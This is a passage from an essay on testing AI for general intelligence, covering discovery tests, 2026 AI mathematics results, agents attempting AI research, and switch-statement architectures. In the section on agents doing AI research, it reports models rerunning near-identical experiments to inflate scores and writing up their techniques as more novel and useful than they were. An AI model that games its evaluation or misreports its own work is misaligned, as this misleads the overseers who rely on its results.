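Experiments and computers can also do much of the marking. Engineers can measure whether a new chip runs faster than the old one, and mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Neither check depends on a judge's taste, which Eugene Goostman and the customized Llama 4 exploited. But people still have to check that the question is the right one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the famous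 problem.

Research also combines many skills over weeks or months. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing that an approach has failed. A builder might prepare a system for each of these skills separately, but a researcher has to use them together when nobody knows the next step.

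All of this holds only if the AI does the work. If a person has the idea and a program does the arithmetic, the discovery is evidence of the person's ability. So for any discovery made with AI, we need to know what people contributed.

### Lovelace, Feigenbaum and Kitano

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). To pass, a machine must produce something, such as a story, through a process it can repeat rather than a hardware fault. Its designers must also be unable to explain how it did this from its structure, stored knowledge and basic functions. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a story-writing program called Brutus, which fails the test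 because they knew how it put its stories together.

The last condition depends as much on how little the designers understand as on how original the machine is. It made more sense when people wrote most AI programs by hand. Today nobody can trace in detail how a language model came to write a particular sentence, so even an unoriginal limerick might pass.

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate human experts, proposed a different test in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003). It is a version of the Turing test that uses expert questions instead of casual conversation. The machine competes with leading practitioners in three fields of science, engineering or medicine. In each field, another leading practitioner acts as judge, posing problems and asking for explanations and theories as they might with a colleague, then tries to tell which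 contestant is the machine. The machine succeeds if at least one of the three judges can't do so reliably.

Feigenbaum's judges would be much harder to distract than the ones who made small talk with GPT-4.5. But the machine only has to talk about science as an expert does, so it could pass by explaining what other people had already discovered.

In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano called for the development, by 2050, of a highly autonomous AI that does science as well as the best human scientists and makes some discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Autonomy matters here because many machines have contributed to Nobel Prizes without being scientists. Kitano also wondered whether such an AI would work as people do. Human scientists have to pick promising questions because they have little time, whereas a machine could generate and check enormous numbers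 of hypotheses.

### Relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made the most specific proposal. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a system that plays the board game Go like a world champion could have invented Go, or found relativity with the information Einstein had. He later turned the second question into a test, which Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls the "Einstein Test". Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported the proposal again and added that he expects AGI within two to three years.

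The cutoff would give the machine a lot of help. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and the idea of four-dimensional spacetime, and mathematicians had a theory of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. The machine would have to get from there to an equation like this:

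$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\, T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. An answer would be easy to mark because the correct equation accounts for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century and predicts that the sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911.

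Keeping the answer out would be much harder. A scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1960, and a library may record the wrong date. Developers also usually finish training a model with feedback from living people, who know that gravity bends space, or from other models trained on texts that say so. Even the question could give the answer away, because asking the machine to "find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity" reveals which problem to work on and that it has a solution.

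The machine might also fail because it had too little text to learn from. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a leading model, so a model trained on it might be poor at everything. To check, researchers could train a second model in the same way on an equal amount of modern text and see whether it could do physics at all.

The number of answers the machine may give also matters. If it produced 10,000 theories of gravity and general relativity happened to be one of them, the examiners would be the ones who discovered it. The machine would have to choose the theory itself, using evidence from before 1911, and the researchers would have to report every run.

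Strictly speaking, Hassabis's task is a hidden test rather than an open-ended one, because the examiners already know the answer from history. It is also fixed, so a company that wanted to pass could choose the training texts and exercises that lead most directly to relativity. Using several discoveries with different cutoff dates, without telling the builders which ones, would make the test harder to game but would require training a new model for every date.

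### Mathematics in 2026

Most of the genuine discoveries so far are in mathematics. In July 2026, the statistician Edgar Dobriban used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove a conjecture about a common method for limiting false positives when researchers test many hypotheses at once. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, had found nothing in about 20 hours. Dobriban chose the problem, ran the model and wrote the paper. He said the model had combined known methods in an unusual way and that the solution was "not especially surprising" in the end.

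The most famous result would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which the function equals zero), which are closely related to how the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim for a larger family of functions.

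People contributed very different amounts to setting the problem, finding the proof and checking it. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved an older result about how many of the zeta function's zeros have the real part that the hypothesis predicts. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* says that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet them. The people in charge did little more than encourage it with messages such as "keep going". Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work.

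In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once, including a proof that none of the zeros in the larger family has a real part above 7/8. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, separates the new tools in each proof from the established ones. It classifies this proof as a combination of methods, "leaning new", and lists several techniques the proof took from published human work. The mathematician Jonathan Keating similarly says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with many of the ideas but hadn't put them together.

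On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the full hypothesis, including the generalized version. In his four-page note, which Hindustan Times summarizes, he says he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me".

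The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it within a day, using several independent checking programs. Alpöge admits that the code is "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

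Mathematicians disagree about what this shows about AI. In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, says he doesn't think "any human was about to find this". Nestor Guillen thinks the back-and-forth that Alpöge described shows AI working "more like a tool". Both could be right, because Claude did mathematics that Alpöge hadn't mastered, but he had pointed it in a promising direction. In August, Claude had hardly any guidance and did not prove the hypothesis. We can't tell how much of the difference was due to Alpöge, because the model and the time it had may also have changed. Anthropic could test this by giving the November model only the statement of the hypothesis, without Alpöge's idea or any text written after his proof.

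OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform are closer to engineering. The transform breaks a signal, such as a recording, into its frequencies, and since 1965 the standard fast method has taken about $n \log n$ steps for $n$ measurements. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer. In November OpenAI went much further, proving that about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations are enough in the standard model of such calculations and that no method in that model can do better. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) reports that this proof too has passed Lean's checks. For a million measurements, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new formula gives less than a quarter of the old figure. Both formulas leave out constant factors, though, which could cancel the saving in practice.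 AI designed these algorithms for a question and a model of calculation that people had set out long before.

Some critics discount results like Dobriban's because the AI only combined what others had already worked out. That seems too strict, since general relativity also combined existing mathematics with existing physics. The Riemann proof may not be a combination of earlier work at all, since Keating's first impression was that it looked completely different from the October proof.

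### Rebuilding what already exists

The best-documented work on large systems is less original. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

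Keeping a program that size consistent takes planning and persistence, so this is impressive evidence of both. But people had already decided what the software should do, and the AI could look at the old version whenever it was unsure how the new one should behave.

Claude did something similar in mathematics when it translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, commented on priorities and offered encouragement. That is more independence than Claude had in the GitHub project or the Riemann proof, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Claude could also build on two earlier projects to formalize it.

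The most independent projects aren't always the most original, and a convincing case of system design would need to be both. The AI would have to decide what the system should do and how it should work, and people would then have to find the system better than what they had.

### Agents that do AI research

AI research would provide such a case, since its product is often a better AI system. Two groups tested this in 2026 using a small version of Hassabis's idea. They gave AI a question that people had recently answered and withheld the answer.

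In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI already had an answer from a paper on SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or could use the internet, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. People chose the problem, the starting point and the measure of success.

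On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but the figure fell to 15% once the researchers accounted for how much its technique slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the techniques sound newer and more useful than they were.

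By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Tests of this kind quickly become outdated as new models are trained on the answers. Coming up with ideas wasn't the only difficulty, though, because even models that could recall the method didn't fully match the original result.

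Kirgis and colleagues used two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data has changed. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, additional computing for experiments and six days, including a 24-hour extension. The researchers who wrote the originals then graded Claude's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

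The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. The researchers noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but the agents tested these ideas on tiny datasets and quickly dropped them. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

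The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind, which may have made them harsher. However, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the team repeated one of the experiments. The study covered only three research questions, and companies have since released better models. Still, the failures are informative because they are failures of judgment, which a test with a fixed score rarely measures.

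### AlphaFold and the narrow discoverer

A narrow system can also make a great discovery. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, often about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Biologists had worked on this problem for 50 years, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold can't plan an experiment, read a paper or decide what is worth studying. People chose the problem, designed the system and trained it on structures that other scientists had spent decades determining.

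A test that required only a Nobel-worthy result would therefore wrongly pass AlphaFold. Kitano's autonomy condition excludes it, as would requiring one system to make discoveries in several unrelated fields. Checking either condition takes a detailed record of who did what. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says that such evidence about AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

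Claude is a much broader system than AlphaFold, since public versions of it write software, take courses and play ARC Prize's games. But it might still be unusually good at mathematics compared with other tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, and the proof doesn't show whether this is so.

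### When a famous problem becomes a target

If companies choose which discoveries to announce, they can try thousands of problems and publish results only for the ones that AI happened to find easy. Naming the problem in advance prevents this, but it gives companies a fixed target and so creates the incentives that Goodhart's law describes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that after earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that were easy for it. He says they can't ask this about the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the challenge people most often named in advance as a warning sign. He is right that this makes the result stronger evidence. But a named problem also attracts the best mathematicians and the most computing power, so solving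 it tells us less about how AI would do on an ordinary problem that gets little attention. An independent group could avoid both biases by drawing unsolved problems at random from a long list, setting a budget for each and publishing every failure.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, declared that AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

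The Riemann proof, which came two months later, illustrates their complaint. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge described Claude's part from a machine-written summary and warned that his account "might make zero sense".

This is a serious objection to using AI this way in mathematics, but a weaker objection to treating the proof as evidence about AI. A proof can demonstrate the machine's ability even if no person can follow it. Whether the machine understands the proof matters more, and Feigenbaum's test would be a good way to find out. A specialist could ask Claude why the chain of transformations has to be as long as it is, which parts are unnecessary, and where else the idea might work. Good answers would be better evidence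 of understanding than 17 million correct lines.

### Why a checker helps so much

AI did very well at mathematics in 2026 and badly at research. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), where they distinguish tasks whose results can be verified from open-ended ones. They use "open-ended" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean work that no automatic checker can score, so the Riemann hypothesis would not count. All three also worked on the study with Kirgis, so their view isn't independent of it.

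A simple calculation shows why a checker makes so much difference. Suppose a system produces a good result in one attempt out of 1,000. With a perfect checker and 5,000 attempts, its chance of finding at least one good result is:

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

If a reviewer replaced the checker and accepted every good result but also 5% of the bad ones, they would accept an average of five good results and about 250 bad ones. Only about 2% of the accepted work would be good. The system would be as capable as before, but somebody would have to search through about 255 papers to find the five good ones.

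Developers can also use a checker in training, by rewarding a model whenever its answer passes. They can't easily train a model this way to choose worthwhile questions. Kirgis and colleagues thought AI reviewers might eventually serve as checkers for this, since the one in their setup never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so that reviewer may simply reject everything, and an outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts.

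Checkable tasks therefore make AI look more capable than it is if we treat them as a sample of all intellectual work. They still include much of mathematics, programming and chip design. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Epoch AI's experiment counts somewhat against this, because its task had a clear numerical score and the models still failed. But each attempt required a training run, so the models could make far fewer attempts than a system searching for a proof.

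### Too hard for most people and too late for a warning

Most people never make a scientific discovery. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test, yet nobody concludes that they lacked general intelligence. Hassabis wants AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's. This sets the standard by the most gifted people who ever lived, much as the employment test sets it by everyone's skills combined. Discovery is therefore better as a way to confirm general intelligence than as a requirement for it, since an AI that fails the test might still match an ordinary person.

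The evidence also arrives slowly. A new drug takes years of trials, and Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery. Lean can check a proof in a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president told the BBC that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times.

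Repeating the test is even harder, because a problem is no longer unsolved after the first success, and later models will have been trained on the solution. A team can't rerun the trial 100 times to estimate a failure rate, as it could with the coffee test. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each took experts days to review.

A discovery may also come too late to serve as a warning. Understanding AI reports that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. If experts can be that wrong about a problem they have studied for their whole careers, they may get no more notice of an AI that can design its own successor, and the successor might already be running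 by the time the AI has proved it can build one.

Smaller trials would give warning long before any AI won a Nobel Prize. Researchers finish papers every week, and each could serve as a fresh test for a few days before its results become public. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. If the authors' grades rose from 1 and 2 towards acceptance over several rounds, that would be a useful sign of progress.

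## Whether many narrow skills add up to general intelligence

Suppose one system made the coffee, earned the degree, did the jobs and proved the theorem. Some people would immediately call it generally intelligent. Others would first want to know how it did these things, because they think a large enough collection of separate, narrow skills could do them all.

### Why it might matter how the machine does it

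Ned Block's imaginary machine holds an hour-long conversation by looking up stored replies. It talks as sensibly as a person but has no intelligence at all, so Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. If the machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of and stored. Block compares this to a man who looks like a genius because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, secretly repeating each one's moves against the other.

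Block doesn't require an intelligent machine to work as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make movies we enjoy, though their minds run on quite different principles, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. If a machine's builders give it general methods of learning and solving problems, he credits the machine with whatever it works out using them. He thinks the imaginary stored-reply machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing but admits that he can't say exactly what this is, so an examiner has no way to check a real machine for it.

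Roitblat applies the same idea to real tests. He argues that we need to know whether a system used general intelligence to get its answers, and we can't learn this from the answers alone. Adding more questions may not help, since a pocket calculator can solve an almost endless number of problems, all of one type. He wants tests to cover several types of problem, including ill-structured ones, in which nobody has fixed the goal or the permitted moves. For example, someone who wants to protect Venice from flooding first has to decide whether to raise the city, put barriers across the entrance to the lagoon or reduce the carbon in the atmosphere.

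This kind of variety is harder to fake, but a builder could still supply a separate program for each type. The "Kludge AI" in Muehlhauser's MIRI post is such a system. He objects that it might not cope with new problems, and it would eventually fail at something we could observe. Block's objection is different because his machine always behaves well, so we have to look inside it to find the fault.

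### Why performance might be enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. He replaced it with a test that people could judge without looking inside the machine, but he didn't expect a single conversation to decide the result. In a 1952 BBC discussion quoted by Shieber, he said each jury would have to judge "quite a number of times".

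The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in a 1985 essay. In *Turing Tests*, a mailing-list summary of the essay, Firschein (1986) quotes Dennett's description of the test as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", a challenge hard enough to satisfy the sternest skeptic. Dennett compared it to a test for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that has them all almost certainly has thousands of other things that the visitor didn't check. Dennett thought conversation worked the same way, since a machine that could keep up with a clever judge would have to be able to do much else.

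Dennett also saw how to game his own city test. Great Falls, Montana, could pass by hiring some musicians, some athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. No town would bother unless passing was worth a lot of money, but passing a famous test is often worth that much to an AI company. In the Turing test, he relied on the judge's freedom to ask anything, and he complained that weakened versions were already common.

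One of Dennett's examples shows that a short question can be a good test, but can also stop working. Suppose city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Changing the verb changes who "they" are, and a reader has to know something about councils and protests to see why. Researchers have since turned sentences like this into benchmarks. Roitblat reports that ten models scored above 85% on one called WinoGrande, but says a model might get such a sentence right just because "fear" is more strongly associated with councilmen. A judge would learn more by making up a new sentence on the spot and then asking what the council was worried about.

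The psychologist Robert French goes further in *Peeking behind the screen*, where he argues that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had experienced the world as people do. He would have the judge ask questions that probe associations people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. In earlier work, he suggested asking how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal.

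GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test doesn't refute French's argument, because most of its judges made small talk. But a language model is trained on what millions of people wrote about breakfast, and may have learned many of the same associations without ever eating it. Block's Martians would also fail French's questions, so the questions are better for detecting human beings than intelligence.

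### The argument that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a Comment in Nature that language models already have human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reasoning, which is close to Turing's. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They think we should judge AI the same way, and add that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates".

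Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the researchers' three levels of evidence. The first includes ordinary conversation, the second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the third requires revolutionary science. The researchers place the best models at the second level and don't require the third, since few people reach it. They don't require a body either, and point to Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

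In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that we should consider where an answer came from. A shopper can usually recognize real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a good answer is better evidence of intelligence when it comes from an unaided person than when it comes from a computer built to produce such answers. He is right that it isn't prejudice to ask for more evidence from machines than from people. But Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could persuade him, which would make every behavioral test useless.

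In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. He says we know that language models work by predicting text, so we don't need intelligence to explain their behavior. He would accept a claim of AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully explain its behavior. This seems too strict, because every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, and people might fail the same test once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. We can also know what engineers trained a model to do without knowing how it does it. Bergen says in Johnson's article that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

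Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar behavior can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could sort pictures they had never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else. The paper also describes a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident.

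This last finding is useful, but it is a difference in behavior, which the researchers could detect in the doubtful cases without examining the models' internals. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also played down AI's mathematical results as mostly rapid recombination of existing techniques, on problems that were sometimes just obscure. They were referring to isolated results, such as proofs of some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, was already a famous problem.

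*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticizes the question more than the argument. It argues that human-level intelligence consists of many interrelated abilities, so a machine might have it in one sense and lack it in another.

The disagreement is clearest over whether learning speed matters. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one. The two do play equally well, but if intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, as Chollet holds, the faster learner is probably more intelligent, and the critics' objection stands.

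### The big switch statement

A switch statement makes a program run one of several pieces of code, depending on its input. Adams and colleagues worried that a builder could pass a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a simple harness that sends each task to a program written just for that task. They didn't say that such a system would be unintelligent. Some people think the human mind is roughly a big switch statement, and the roadmap leaves this possibility open without encouraging anyone to build AI that way.

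A plain switch handles tasks poorly when they need more than one skill. With 100 programs it can do 100 tasks, but 100 skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A builder who wrote a separate program for every combination would face the same kind of explosive growth as the builder of Block's table. Letting the programs pass results to one another would require fewer programs. A program that translates French and another that solves equations could then take turns on an algebra problem written in French.

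Other mixtures are harder to split. Suppose a van has to make ten deliveries and a bridge closes at noon. The best route depends on when the van would reach the bridge, which depends on the route. A route program and a timetable program can't solve this by taking one turn each. They have to keep exchanging partial results, and something has to decide when the plan is good enough. A harness that could arrange this for any two of its programs, including pairs its builders had never considered, would no longer be simple, and much of the system's intelligence would be in it.

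Adams and his co-authors add that many of their tasks require learning, so even a switch would have to choose between specialized programs that "in themselves could handle a great deal of learning". They are right that this would make the system much more capable, but if each program learned only its own job, the system would improve at 100 tasks and still be unable to do the 101st. Their example is IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 but would have needed substantial reprogramming to work in healthcare. They compare such reprogramming to performing brain surgery on a person each time that person faces a new sort of task.

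The roadmap's measure of progress could still reward a system that only switches between separate programs. The roadmap says that developers could reasonably claim to be "almost there" if their system did well in 90% of the roadmap's areas of competence, across several scenarios. With enough programs, a switching system might reach 90% and be no closer to handling a new task. The roadmap also suggests a better test, which sets a few dozen closely related tasks in surroundings that the builders don't know beforehand, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook.

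### Telling a switch from a general system

An examiner could start with tasks that lie between two known ones, like the delivery problem, and choose the pairs at random after the builders have frozen the system. The examiner could also invent a piece of laboratory software, with made-up commands and a short manual, and ask the system to use it on a problem it can already solve in other ways. A plain switch would have no program for the new tool, but a general system should be able to read the manual and make some progress, despite some mistakes.

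It would be even more informative to watch the system learn. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system's score at time $t$ $S(t)$ and argues that intelligence is closer to the rate at which this score rises:

$$S'(t) = \frac{dS}{dt}$$

A program that never changes learns at a rate of zero, however high its score. Suppose one system scores 80 on a task and still scores 80 after a day of practice, while another goes from 20 to 60. An ordinary test before or after the practice would rank the first system higher, although only the second has learned anything. For a fair comparison, the task has to be new to both, since a system that starts near the top has little room to improve.

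A switch made up of learning programs could do well here too, if the task happened to suit one of them. To detect that, the examiner needs to know whether learning one thing helps the system learn another. Suppose a fresh copy of the system needs $n_0$ practice rounds to master game B, and an identical copy that has already learned game A needs $n_1$. The share of practice saved is:

$$T = \frac{n_0 - n_1}{n_0}$$

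If the fresh copy needs 100 rounds and the experienced one needs 60, $T$ is 40%. If separate programs learn the two games and share nothing, $T$ will be about zero, no matter how quickly each program learns. People should be tested on the same pairs of games, because they don't always carry much skill over from one game to another either.

Block's machine could pass all these tests if its programmers had foreseen every lesson and stored answers that improved as if it were learning, so no behavior can refute his argument in principle. But machines that people can build can't store an answer to everything and have to produce some answers another way. How they do this matters mainly because it affects how they will do on other tasks, and examiners can learn a lot about that without looking inside them.

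### Where language models fit

A language model learns translation, algebra and programming through a single training process and can combine them in one answer, so it isn't just a switch between separate skills. Many current models do contain switches, which send each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks. But training determines how the work is divided, and the divisions rarely match tasks that a person would name. Specialized parts don't rule out general intelligence, since brains have them too.

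A new task is harder to define when a system has been trained on almost every kind of task that people have published. Perhaps nobody has ever asked for a rental agreement in the form of a sonnet, but models have been trained on thousands of rental agreements and thousands of sonnets. Roitblat thinks current models can solve a problem only if their training text contains patterns to paraphrase. That is hard to reconcile with models' proofs of previously unproved results, unless "paraphrase" is defined broadly enough to include nearly all of mathematics.

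Still, broad skill hasn't always carried over to other tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored very low on the visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers*, and a person who could reason and write code as well as it does would almost certainly have done better.

In *The flawed Turing test*, Armstrong imagines an AI built to track rats that unexpectedly passes a Turing test. This would be strong evidence of general intelligence because nobody had prepared the AI for the test. Early language models provided some evidence of this kind, since developers trained them to predict text and then found that they could also translate it. Developers now train models on many of the tasks that customers and benchmarks are likely to set, so success on those tasks is weaker evidence.

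Learning is also a mixed case. A model can pick up an invented word or an unfamiliar game during a conversation. But the conversation usually doesn't change its network, so it has to start again in the next one unless other software has saved notes. In Wang's terms, its score may rise during one conversation and return to where it started in the next. A person who forgot every new skill overnight could still be very intelligent, but would struggle to learn a job.

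### What a score predicts

People who do well on an IQ test tend to do somewhat better than average at many other things. In the comments on his post with Wigmore, Goertzel pointed out that this needn't be true of an AI designed differently from a human mind.

Wang's explanation is that people start out with fairly similar abilities, so someone who scores higher later has probably learned faster. Computer systems can start at any level of ability, and a high score may come from a program that can't learn at all. Roitblat adds that training can break the link between a score and the ability behind it. A large vocabulary is some evidence of ability in a child who picked up the words from experience, but a model's designers determine its vocabulary. He also cites the College Board's figure that 20 hours of practice raises SAT scores by 115 points, and language models have access to far more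 practice material than any student could memorize.

To find out whether scores predict other abilities in machines, researchers would need results from many AI systems on both public tests and varied tasks that nobody had announced. A strong correlation wouldn't be enough, because Muehlhauser's Kludge AIs would probably show one too if some had more hardware than others. Researchers can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related among systems with equal computing power:

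$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

Here $A$ is the score on a public test, $B$ is performance on the unannounced tasks and $C$ is computing power. Suppose computing power has a correlation of 0.9 with the test score and 0.8 with performance on the unannounced tasks. If the correlation between the test score and performance on those tasks is 0.72, the partial correlation is zero, and the score adds nothing to a prediction based on computing power. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the partial correlation is about 0.69, so the score improves the prediction.

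Even this could mislead, because extra computing power might be what makes a system more general. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take identical copies of a model, train some of them on material for one public test, and give all of them the same unannounced tasks. They could also give people comparable practice and see how much it helped them on other tasks. If the trained copies improved on the public test but on nothing else, their higher scores would be evidence only of practice.
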